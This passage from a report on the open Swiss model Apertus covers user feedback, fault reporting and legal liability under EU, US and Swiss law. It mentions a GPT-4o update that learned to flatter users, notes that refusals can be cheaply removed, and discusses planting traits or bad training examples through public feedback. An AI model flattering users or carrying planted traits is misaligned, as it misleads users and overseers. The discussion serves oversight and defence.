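A deployer can also withdraw faulty instructions to limit the damage before anyone knows the cause. Mushkani tested such a procedure on made-up incidents. The average time to a fix was 30.5 hours when anyone could contribute instructions under light moderation, and 5.6 hours when maintainers reviewed them and chosen organisations could block a suspect one. These times depend on the test's assumptions, and a real office might be much slower.

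If the fault is in the model, the association has to tell the host or the developer, who then tries to reproduce it. To do so, they need the question, the standing instructions, the earlier messages, the settings and the exact version of the model. The developer then writes a test, such as 200 questions about legal deadlines with known answers, to find out how common the fault is and whether a correction works. The corrected version then has to reach hosts and owners of private copies, which can take a long time.

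| Step | Who has to act | How the report gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | User | The wrong answer looks right |
| Report it | User or deployer | They don't know where to send it |
| Reproduce it | Host and developer | The report leaves out the version, settings or earlier messages |
| Turn it into a test | Developer | Staff correct one example and move on |
| Correct it | Developer | The correction damages another ability |
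| Adopt the new version | Hosts, deployers and owners of copies | They keep the old one |

Finding the cause of a problem can be hard even with full access to the model. The Apertus team left the charter training out of the released 70B model because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. Xu and colleagues later traced the problem to inconsistent settings, between two training stages, for the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the charter training left most abilities unchanged.

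To trace a fault, the team gives the same prompts to the versions of the model saved after each stage of training and checks at which stage the fault appeared. Fully open developers can let outsiders do the same by publishing their intermediate versions, as the Apertus team has done.

### The repetition fault in Apertus 1.0

Complaints about the first Apertus centred on long conversations, where the model's answers would break down, especially when the user changed language. This is a serious fault in a model for Switzerland, where one office may deal with German, French and Italian on the same day.

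The developers' benchmarks had not measured how the model performs in long conversations. Many benchmarks check answers to single questions, so a model that starts to fail at the twentieth message can still score well.

In response, the team added an automatic test for repetition that counts repeated n-grams, which are runs of a fixed number of words or tokens. For example, "the rent is due" written three times in a row contains ten runs of three words, but only four different ones, so six of the ten (60%) are repeats. Normal prose of that length would have almost none. A computer can calculate this for thousands of answers without analysing their meaning.

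The team used the measure to track version 1.5 through training. In the 8B model, the share of answers that broke down fell from 2.9% after the first round of instruction training to 1.1% in the final version. In the 70B model, it fell from 11.2% to 3.3%. Most of the 70B's improvement came during preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that a judge rates highly.

These figures do not show that the fault users complained about has become rarer, because they compare stages of version 1.5 with each other, not with the released version 1.0. Xu and colleagues report 8.4% for an unfinished version of the first 70B model, but that figure comes from a separate experiment, and they warn against comparing scores between such experiments. They also measure repetition in answers to a small set of benchmarks, which are a poor substitute for long conversations that switch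 between languages.

Other results are mixed. The new models are better at finding and combining information in long texts. On RULER, a test of this ability, the 8B's score at about 64,000 tokens rose from 59.6 to 68.3 between the two releases, and the 70B's from 69.4 to 77.0. Models that do this better may also be more likely to stay coherent in long conversations. But in a training experiment with an 8B model that reasons before answering, about a quarter of the reasoning texts became repetitive and never finished. The team measured the more encouraging 1.1% and 3.3% with reasoning switched off.

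The weights of both generations are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could settle the question by running the same few hundred long conversations, with changes of language, on each and counting the breakdowns.

The complaint has also led to research that could help hosts. One group detected approaching breakdowns from signals inside the 8B model before any repetition appeared in the text, most reliably from the fifteenth layer onwards. A host that runs the weights could watch for those signals, stop the answer and start it again. A host can also change a setting to make recently used tokens less likely, which is a cruder remedy but needs no new weights.

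This case is good evidence that users find faults that a careful team missed. It is weaker evidence for non-profit hosting, because Xu and colleagues do not say whether the complaints came from people using the Utility, a commercial host or their own copies.

### The agreement with Proton

The agreement to add Apertus 1.5 to Proton's Lumo assistant, announced on 17 September 2026, makes the model an option for tens of millions of users, Anchisi reports. Proton is a company, but its main shareholder since 2024 has been the non-profit Proton Foundation, so it doesn't fit clearly into either category in the debate over whether companies or non-profits should host public models.

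Proton stores Lumo conversations with what it calls zero-access encryption, meaning that it cannot read the stored text. The model still has to process the text of a question to answer it. Users can send anonymised feedback on Apertus's answers, which Proton can pass to the researchers only if the user consents.

Imanol Schlag calls the arrangement "a game changer" and describes real-world feedback as the one thing open models have lacked. The team had clearly received some feedback before, since it knew about the repetition fault, but a regular supply from a large service is new.

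The announcement marked the start of the arrangement, so it contains no results. It does not give the number of Lumo users who choose Apertus over the other models, which matters more than the size of Lumo's audience. If one user in a thousand picks it, only 20,000 people in an audience of 20 million will use Apertus, and only some of those will send feedback. A useful first report from the partners would give the number of chats, the number of feedback messages, and the number of faults the team reproduced and corrected as a result.

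Proton has taken on much of the role that Tan and colleagues want public institutions to play. It runs a public model for a mass audience and has agreed to share what users report, while Public AI does not promise to pass on particular faults. A funder who cares mainly about feedback could therefore require an agreement like Proton's from any host it supports, whether a company or a charity.

### How many reports to expect

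Even a busy service may hear very little about a particular fault. As an invented example, suppose people have a million chats with Apertus each month, a fault appears in one chat in 10,000, and 1% of the people affected report it. The fault then affects 100 people a month, and one of them can be expected to report it:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 report a month

This is only an average. If people decide independently whether to report, the chance of at least one report in a month is

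1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

In more than a third of months, then, a fault that affects 100 people would produce no report at all.

Staff may also dismiss a single report as a fluke or the user's own mistake. Suppose they investigate only when they receive at least two in the same month. The chance of that is about 26%. If the million chats are divided equally among five hosts that don't share their reports, the chance that any of the five receives at least two falls to about 8%. A fault can therefore go uninvestigated when hosts don't share reports, even if users report problems as asked.

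Making faults easier to report is probably the cheapest improvement. If 3% of affected users reported a fault instead of 1%, the chance of at least one report in a month would rise from 63% to 95%. At the 1% rate, a host would need three times as many users to reach 95%.

The calculation overestimates how many reports the host will receive about faults that users rarely notice. Users can easily tell when an answer repeats itself, but few can spot a wrong drug dose. If only one affected person in 20 realises that the answer was wrong, and 1% of those report it, the host can expect one report every 20 months.

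The first Apertus seems to fit this pattern. Users complained mainly about repetition, even though the original 8B model invented answers to 71.9% of short factual questions in a test the team ran for the later release. Those questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, but the rate is still very high. Developers should not take a lack of complaints about accuracy as a sign that a model is accurate. Benchmarks with known answers are much better than user feedback at finding these errors.

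### Who complains and who stays silent

Feedback is even less useful for finding misuse. Someone who asks Apertus for a phishing email and gets a convincing one has no reason to complain. The recipient might complain, but usually can't tell whether a model wrote the email, or which one.

Honest users have reason to complain when the model refuses them, and the new Apertus is cautious enough that this will happen often. Complaints about safety will therefore come mostly from people who think the model is too cautious. Many of them will be right, but a developer who followed the majority would keep loosening the refusals and hear almost nothing from people who benefited when it loosened one that should have stayed in place. The team needs to repeat its tests with harmful requests each time it relaxes a refusal.

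Some groups of honest users will also report faults more often than others. In another invented example, 2% of German speakers who encounter a fault report it, but only 0.2% of Serbian speakers do, perhaps because the feedback form is in German. If both groups used the model equally and encountered the fault equally often, the developers would receive ten German reports for every Serbian one. They might conclude that the model works well in Serbian, the language in which their own reviewers found its safe behaviour weakest. Dividing the number of reports by the number of chats in each language would not solve this, since the reporting rates differ. The team would have to pay people to test the model in the languages that produce few reports.

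Inviting under-represented groups helps, but it may not be enough to ensure that feedback covers each group well. Mushkani recruited participants through organisations for disabled people, immigrants, older people, women and LGBTQ+ people, among others. Of the resulting prompts, 7.6% contained the word "wheelchair", while "LGBTQ+" and "Indigenous" each appeared in only about 1%. Mushkani cites these differences as a reason to set minimum levels of coverage for each group.

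Developers can partly make up for a shortage of feedback by using conversations that people have already shared. Researchers from Ai2 and several universities built WildChat, an open collection of about a million conversations, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. The Apertus team could give these users' messages to its own model. It could pick out long conversations that change language and run the repetition measure on them. This would not exactly reproduce a real Apertus conversation, because users' later messages respond to ChatGPT's answers. People who accept recording in return for free access may also avoid the sensitive subjects on which a wrong answer does the most harm.

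### When a model learns to please

Ratings are easier to collect than written reports, since a user only has to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can also train a model on them without reading any conversations. But people do not always prefer the answer that is best for them. The tenant in Geneva would probably rate the answer that allowed her 60 days higher than the correct one.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Each rating may have been sincere, but together they rewarded the model for agreeing with users.

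The Apertus team has so far used another model as the judge in its preference training. In the main stage for the 8B model, Apertus writes 12 answers to each prompt, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen scores them for helpfulness. Training then makes Apertus more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write ones like the lowest.

Xu and colleagues also considered scoring truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but dropped these to save time after finding that all four scores tend to rise and fall together. The correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness was 0.64, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. That is fairly strong, but the judge can still find a wrong answer helpful. Replacing the judge with Lumo's users would capture real human preferences, but the same problem would remain because most users cannot check the facts.

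Preference training can also damage abilities that nobody rates. Training on preference data without images improved most of the Apertus models' image skills but made them worse at marking where an object is in a picture. The models still found the object but drew the box around it too loosely, which lowered their scores by about 17 points on one family of tests. The team found the problem only because it was also testing that skill, and it accepted the loss for this release.

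Using ratings to decide what to investigate would be safer than training on them. If ratings for Italian answers suddenly fell, for example, staff could read the conversations that users had agreed to share and write a test for any problem they found. This is slower, but someone who knows the right answer would have a chance to catch a wrong one that users like.

### Reporting by outside researchers

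Security specialists and academics who deliberately test models can find misuse that ordinary feedback misses, but they too struggle to get their findings to the right people. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belong to AI companies, cybersecurity bodies and public databases of AI incidents, and none belongs to a developer of a public-interest model.

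Many researchers who look for flaws did not know these reporting systems existed, or which one to use. Some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Partly as a result, people often post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them as soon as the developer does.

The forms also vary widely in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. A short form attracts more reports but may not collect enough detail for staff to reproduce the fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where that person was. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave a blank box for everything else.

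For an open model, those details may not be enough. A report about Apertus would also have to identify the host, the serving software, any compression and any further training. Suppose a researcher finds that AI Singapore's modified Apertus gives dangerous medical advice on Featherless. The fault may come from AI Singapore's training or from the original Swiss weights. AI Singapore, the Swiss team, Featherless and Ollama all need the report. Recipients do not normally pass reports on, so the researcher would have to find and complete up to four different forms.

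Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. The researcher answers a few questions about the kind of flaw, and the form then shows only the relevant fields. Just six fields are compulsory. The system produces a standard, machine-readable report, which the researcher can send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download and send privately. Hugging Face, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked on the system, as did the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates reports of software flaws.

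Hugging Face's involvement is the most promising part for public-interest models, because most people download them there. A link to the form on every model's page would let users of a modified copy report a flaw even if its publisher is anonymous. The Apertus team could arrange to receive reports about any model that names Apertus as its parent. But somebody at each organisation would still have to read the reports, and a form that makes it easy to contact ten organisations will also bring each of them more poor reports.

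In many countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime whatever the purpose, so a researcher who saves a model's output as evidence may break the law. Only one of the 12 systems gives guidance on this. Only three let people report anonymously, which may discourage those who fear a lawsuit or trouble with an employer.

Longpre and colleagues consulted researchers, developers and people who run reporting systems, so the resulting form may suit a security specialist better than a tenant who got a wrong deadline from the model. A button beside the answer is more useful to the tenant, if the association or the host fills in the technical details.

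### Privacy against inspection

Developers may need to see a long conversation to reproduce a fault. For the repetition fault, the final bad answer would not be enough, because the cause may lie in the thirty messages before it. Those messages may include the user's name, health problems and dispute with a landlord.

Removing names from feedback only partly protects users. "A nurse in a village of 300 people who is suing the mayor over a roof" can identify one person without a name. Developers can protect the user better by removing more detail, but this makes the fault harder to reproduce.

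A host could detect some faults without anyone reading a chat by using measures like the repetition count. It could calculate the figure for each answer as the model produces it, then keep only the number, the language and the model version. In an encrypted service, the user's own device could do the calculation. If breakdowns doubled in Italian, the developers would see the increase and could write their own Italian conversations until they reproduced the fault. No simple count can detect an error such as a wrong legal deadline.

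Mushkani suggests publishing some information about deployers' standing instructions and restricting the rest. A city office could publish who wrote its instructions, when they changed and which complaints led to a change, but let only authorised reviewers see any sensitive text. This approach suits instructions better than conversations, because an office writes instructions in its public role. A tenant who asks for advice has not agreed to have her conversation inspected, and she should decide whether to share it.

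Relying on users' consent to share their chats makes the sample less representative, because people with the most sensitive problems are probably the least willing to give it. Developers may therefore know least about the model's advice on subjects such as abortion, debt or immigration. A deployer that specialises in one of these subjects could test the model with invented cases and report any faults without revealing a client's information.

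### Planted feedback

Learning from public feedback also gives people a way to influence the model. A political group could praise every answer that favours its side, or a company could mark down answers that mention a rival's product. Encryption and anonymity make this harder to detect, since a host that knows little about its users will struggle to tell a thousand people from one person with a thousand accounts.

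The risk from false ratings is greatest where honest feedback is scarce. Fifty false ratings a month would barely matter among 5,000 real ratings of German answers on a subject, but they would outnumber the real ones if answers in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, received only 40.

A small amount of data can also change how a model handles a small language. The first Apertus tended to mix up the six varieties of Romansh. For version 1.5, the Apertus team added 30,000 translation examples, 5,000 for each variety, to a training set of 3.7 million conversations, so they made up less than 1% of the total. People who compared translations from German into one variety, Sursilvan, gave the first 8B model an average of 51.8 out of 100 and the new one 77.1. If 30,000 well-made examples can improve translation that much, a similar number of bad ones could probably do a lot of damage.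 An attacker would need the developers to train on those examples, which is a good reason not to feed public contributions straight into training.

Reading the contributions first would catch crude attacks but perhaps not subtle ones. When the team investigated why version 1.5 sometimes names the wrong maker, it found no text in its instruction and preference data that gave the model another company's identity. Xu and colleagues suspect a less visible cause, citing research in which a model took on another model's identity from training text even though every mention of that identity had been removed. If harmless-looking text can pass on a trait by accident, someone might also be able to use it to plant one deliberately.

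The team's handling of the repetition fault avoids most of this danger. The developers learned from users' complaints what to measure, then built the measure themselves. Had the complaints been false, staff would have found nothing to reproduce and would have lost some time. A group could still waste a lot of staff time by sending thousands of false reports, and a small team might then overlook the real ones. To guard against this, the developers could reasonably look first at reports from established deployers such as the Canton of Ticino, which is identifiable and has people who can answer questions about what went wrong.

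## Who is legally responsible for harm today

Suppose Apertus gives a woman in Lyon the wrong dose for a drug and she ends up in hospital. A regulator can fine the developer or the host if they didn't take the precautions the law required, but the fine goes to the state. To get compensation, the woman has to find someone who is legally liable for her injury, and that may not be the organisation a regulator could fine.

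The EU has a detailed statute for regulators to enforce, the AI Act, and is about to replace its rules on compensation for defective products. American courts mostly apply general principles much older than AI. Switzerland has no general AI statute.

### The developer's duties under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a model is the body that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The amended Act also covers providers outside the EU (scope clause, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the makers of Apertus have duties in the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the provider of a jointly built model is usually the coordinator of the consortium, and sometimes the consortium itself.

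A foreign developer can avoid these duties by explicitly excluding use in the EU. Whoever then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Apertus team chose instead to follow European rules.

The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary, but they are exempt from the documentation and information requirements. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there.

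Xu and colleagues report that the first Apertus release came with a disclosure based on the EU's template. The Swiss team also left out web pages whose owners had opted out of automated collection, even where older collections included them. The exemption probably saves the team less work than it saves an ordinary open-weight developer, because a fully open developer publishes most of the technical documentation anyway.

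A model can lose the exemption if its developer makes money from it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this broadly. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, collecting personal data in return for access counts as monetisation unless it is strictly for security and brings no commercial gain. The Apertus gated download collects contact details to send updates. Warnings about faults are close to a security purpose and the universities sell nothing, so the model probably keeps the exemption, though the universities would be unwise to use the contact list for fundraising.

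The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a month before the first Apertus release. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

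### Where Apertus stands against the thresholds

Developers have stricter duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are great enough to cause harm on a large scale. The legal presumption is that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the first 70B Apertus, this gives

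6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

Version 1.5 added about 2 trillion tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion for the 8B model. The threshold applies to the cumulative total, so these count on top of the original 15 trillion.

| Model | Tokens in total | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Further tokens equal to one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 5.0 trillion |
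| Apertus 1.0 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 5.0 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% | 6.3 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | 5.7 trillion |

Training each of the four models took more than 10^23 operations, the level above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. None reaches the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, though the 70B is not very far below it. Training version 1.5 of the 70B on another 6.8 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold, as would training a new 70B model from scratch on about 24 trillion.

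If Apertus 2.0 exceeded the threshold, its developers would lose the open-source exemption. They would also have to notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though this last duty would matter little once the weights were free to download.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so a provider can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The first Apertus used 63% of the threshold computation but performed roughly like GPT-3.5, which suggests that computation is a poor guide to danger when developers' training efficiency varies so much.

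### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who fine-tune a model could in principle take on a provider's duties for the modified model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, says the European Commission's test is whether they significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional.

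One-third of 6.3 × 10^24 is 2.1 × 10^24, which is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. The token count is the same for the 8B because model size cancels out of the calculation. At the commercial rates Sanders and Schneier used for the first release, training the 70B on that many tokens would cost very roughly $11 million to $30 million.

AI Singapore stayed far below this threshold when it trained the first 8B Apertus on 6.4 million examples. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, they totalled 6.4 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 5-trillion-token threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Even restoring dangerous knowledge that a developer had filtered out took at most 305 million tokens, or 0.006% of the threshold, in the study that Maiwald and colleagues discuss.

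The one-third rule is sensible for a company that adapts a model to legal or medical vocabulary, which would otherwise face a lot of paperwork for a small change. But the rule measures only how much computation the modifier uses, and dangerous changes often need little. The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could find a change below it significant, and the guidelines don't bind courts. If a modifier becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification. Freshfields adds that modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original computation should use one-third of 10^23 operations, or one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. This is awkward for anyone modifying a large model whose maker doesn't disclose that figure. For a model the size of the 70B Apertus, training on only about 79 billion tokens would reach the lower threshold.

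### Hosts and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for hosts. A host that offers a chat page under its own name is probably the provider of an AI "system", meaning a model plus the interface and other software that make it usable. A tenants' association in Lyon that built its own chatbot on a hosted model would probably be both a provider and a "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses a system except for personal, non-professional purposes.

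Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images and sound so that software can recognise them as generated. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking. The Utility's chat page opened in 2025, so if Public AI is a provider in the EU, its extra time has just ended. These rules exempt neither open-source software nor charities.

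Heavier duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. The Omnibus moved the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety parts in regulated products. Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system that its provider presents as suitable for anything counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. A host could therefore take on these duties without meaning to, and a sentence in its terms excluding high-risk uses could prevent that.

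Developers of open models may also need written agreements with companies that use their models in high-risk systems. A company that builds such a system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. The European Union now allows regulators to fine breaches of this duty. On a literal reading, a firm in Milan that used Apertus to rank job applicants would need a signed agreement with the Swiss team, which might not know the firm exists. Regulators have until December 2027 to explain how that would work.

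### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The woman in Lyon would probably do better under product liability rules, which require the maker of a defective product to pay for the injury it causes even if the maker was not careless. The EU's existing directive dates from 1985, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. The new directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, clearly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Both existing versions of Apertus came out earlier, so the new directive will matter mainly for future versions and for new services built on them.

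A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order the maker to hand over evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a tenant who missed the deadline for contesting a rent increase would get no compensation under it.

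Even the patient with the wrong dose could lose her case. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* who had followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, a misprint for minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and not part of the physical paper. The new directive likewise excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot's maker would argue that the dose was also mere information, and the patient would reply that a program which invents doses is faulty software. Her argument seems better, since the program composed the advice itself, but no court has yet decided this under the new rules.

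Free and open-source software is outside the directive if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing the Apertus weights closely fits this exemption, because two public universities give the model away and anyone may change and share it. Supply becomes commercial if the developer charges for the software, or uses people's personal data for anything except the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. As with the AI Act, the email list is the only obvious weakness in the case for exemption.

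It is less certain whether a non-profit host is covered. Public AI supplies a running service, which includes Amazon's commercial filter, so it can't simply rely on Apertus being open-source. Its better argument is that it doesn't act commercially. Not charging users supports that argument but doesn't settle it, because companies also give products away in the course of business. The Utility is currently funded by grants and donated machines, so it probably isn't covered. If it introduced the advertising or subscriptions it plans to explore, it would probably be covered, and injured users could then sue it. The revenue could also pay for safety staff.

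A company that commercially supplies a defective product built on Apertus is liable for faults in the free components as well as in its own, while the non-commercial maker of those components stays protected. For example, Proton offers Apertus to its customers through Lumo, and it could not defend itself by proving that an error came from Apertus's weights. However, Proton can test the model before offering it and can buy insurance.

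Someone who modifies a model can become a manufacturer under this directive far more easily than they can become a provider under the AI Act. They become one by substantially changing the product, for example by creating a new hazard that its maker had not foreseen, and then supplying it commercially. A company that sold a version of Apertus with its refusals removed could therefore be liable even if the training cost only a few dollars. A hobbyist who gave the same file away would probably be exempt as a non-commercial supplier of free software.

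In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for harm caused by carelessness. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims whose loss falls outside product liability therefore depend on each country's own law of fault. Such laws can still be enough. In September 2025, a Hamburg court treated a false statement by the chatbot Grok about the campaign group Campact as xAI's own, and ordered the company to stop Grok from repeating it.

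### Negligence and product liability in the United States

An American claimant would usually start with negligence. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Negligence is hardest to prove against the developer of an open model, because a modifier, a host and a user may each have made their own choices between the download and the harm. A deliberate crime by one of them can break the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. People have been removing refusals from open models for years, so developers can hardly claim they could not foresee it, but a court would still have to decide what a careful developer should have done about it.

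A host or deployer is closer to the harm and easier to sue, and its legal position weakens once it has received a complaint. If Public AI ignored three reports that Apertus was giving a wrong dose, the lawyer for a later victim would show those reports to the jury. This gives hosts a reason to act on feedback, but it also gives a host worried about being sued a reason not to collect any.

Most states allow strict product liability claims, which require no proof of carelessness, against businesses that sell or distribute products. Courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before his suicide. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also allowed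 a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on either point. The claim against Google is a warning to model developers, although Google's ties to Character Technologies were much closer than the Swiss team's ties to an unknown downloader.

Warnings can help a defendant against a defamation claim. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist who received the statement had been warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the statement, and because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. A case would be harder to defend if thousands of readers had believed a false statement.

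Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that others provide. It covers a forum that hosts a user's defamatory post, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot because the model composes the answer, and a service loses protection for content it helped create. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a 2023 hearing, but the Court did not decide the question, and no federal appeals court appears to have settled it for chatbots. Hugging Face has a stronger claim to protection when it only stores weights that someone else uploaded, but Section 230 does not protect it from federal criminal charges.

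California and New York have passed laws for frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish certain safety information and report critical incidents. Its full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Training the latest 70B Apertus model took about 7% as many operations as the Californian threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on large developers. Neither law lets a victim sue for compensation.

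ETH Zurich and EPFL are public institutions of a foreign state, so they could probably claim immunity in American courts unless an exception applied, such as the one for commercial activity. Metagov, an American non-profit, has no such protection. The Utility is one of Metagov's projects and not a separate charity, so a claimant would probably sue Metagov.

### Switzerland

In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adjust existing laws sector by sector instead of copying the AI Act. It asked for draft legislation by the end of 2026. Until Parliament passes new legislation, general law applies. The Swiss Product Liability Act largely follows the EU's old directive, including the uncertainty about software. It excludes products that the maker neither made for sale nor supplied as part of a business.

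When public employees unlawfully cause harm in their official work, the injured person generally has to claim against the public body, not the employee. The researchers behind Apertus are therefore unlikely to face personal claims, although a court would have to accept that publishing the model was official work.

The Geneva tenant who missed her deadline probably has her best claim against the tenants' association. It offered her advice as one of its members, so she may have a contractual claim if it was careless in relying on an unchecked chatbot. She has no contract with the developers, and Swiss law rarely compensates purely financial loss outside a contract.

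### What the licence and the use policy can do

The developers of Apertus release the model under the Apache 2.0 licence. They offer it "as is", without promising that it works, and exclude liability for damage unless the law requires otherwise or they agree to it in writing. This protects them well against claims by a company that downloads the model and loses money because of a bug.

The disclaimer gives the developers much less protection against anyone else. The woman in Lyon never accepted the licence, and a contract between two parties cannot take away a third person's right to sue for her injury. Even people who did accept the licence keep some rights. Makers cannot contract out of liability under the EU's product liability rules, and under Swiss law nobody can exclude liability in advance for gross negligence or intentional harm. The developers' protection under the new directive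 comes from the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software rather than from the disclaimer.

The Apache licence also permits any use, so the restrictions on Apertus come from the use policy that people accept before downloading the weights. Suppose Anna accepts the policy, downloads the weights and gives a copy to Ben. The Apache licence gives Ben permission to use them, because its terms extend to everyone who receives the work. He never agreed to the use policy, so the developers can't sue him for breaking it. They could sue Anna if they found out that she had broken it herself.

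Some developers have tried to restrict how their models are used, even after others pass them on. BLOOM and the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, came with "responsible AI" licences that forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions. Copyright law could make these conditions enforceable. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, even though the software is free. But copyright protects human creative work, and it is doubtful whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers a computer calculates during training, qualify. If they don't, users need no licence to copy them, and breaking the licence's conditions doesn't infringe copyright. No developer appears to have tested this by suing someone who misused an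 open model.

A use policy still has practical value against those who accept it. In the original Apertus policy, users agree to cover ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a deployer's customer sued the universities, the universities could ask the deployer to pay. A host can enforce its own policy more simply, by closing an account. Prosecutors don't need a policy, because Ben's use of a model for fraud is a crime whether or not he agreed to avoid it.

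### Who answered for sexual images made with open models

Sexual images are a good test of these rules because the harm is common and several people usually handle copies of the model. For example, someone trains an open-weight image model on pornography, or makes a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that changes what the model draws. Someone else builds a website around it. A user then uploads a photograph of a classmate, and the site returns a realistic nude image of them.

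In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites, which together had received 200 million visits in six months. The complaint described how people had adapted open-source image models for this purpose, but Chiu did not sue the models' original developers. One operator settled in 2025 for $100,000 and agreed to stop.

Federal prosecutors have also charged users. In 2024 they accused Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, citing a constitutional right to keep obscene material at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. That right does not cover images of real children. The government appealed the dismissal.

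No court appears to have held the developer of an open image model liable for what people did with an altered copy. A company that runs its own model is easier to sue. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026, Ashley St. Clair, one of the people depicted, sued xAI, which had both built the model and generated the pictures.

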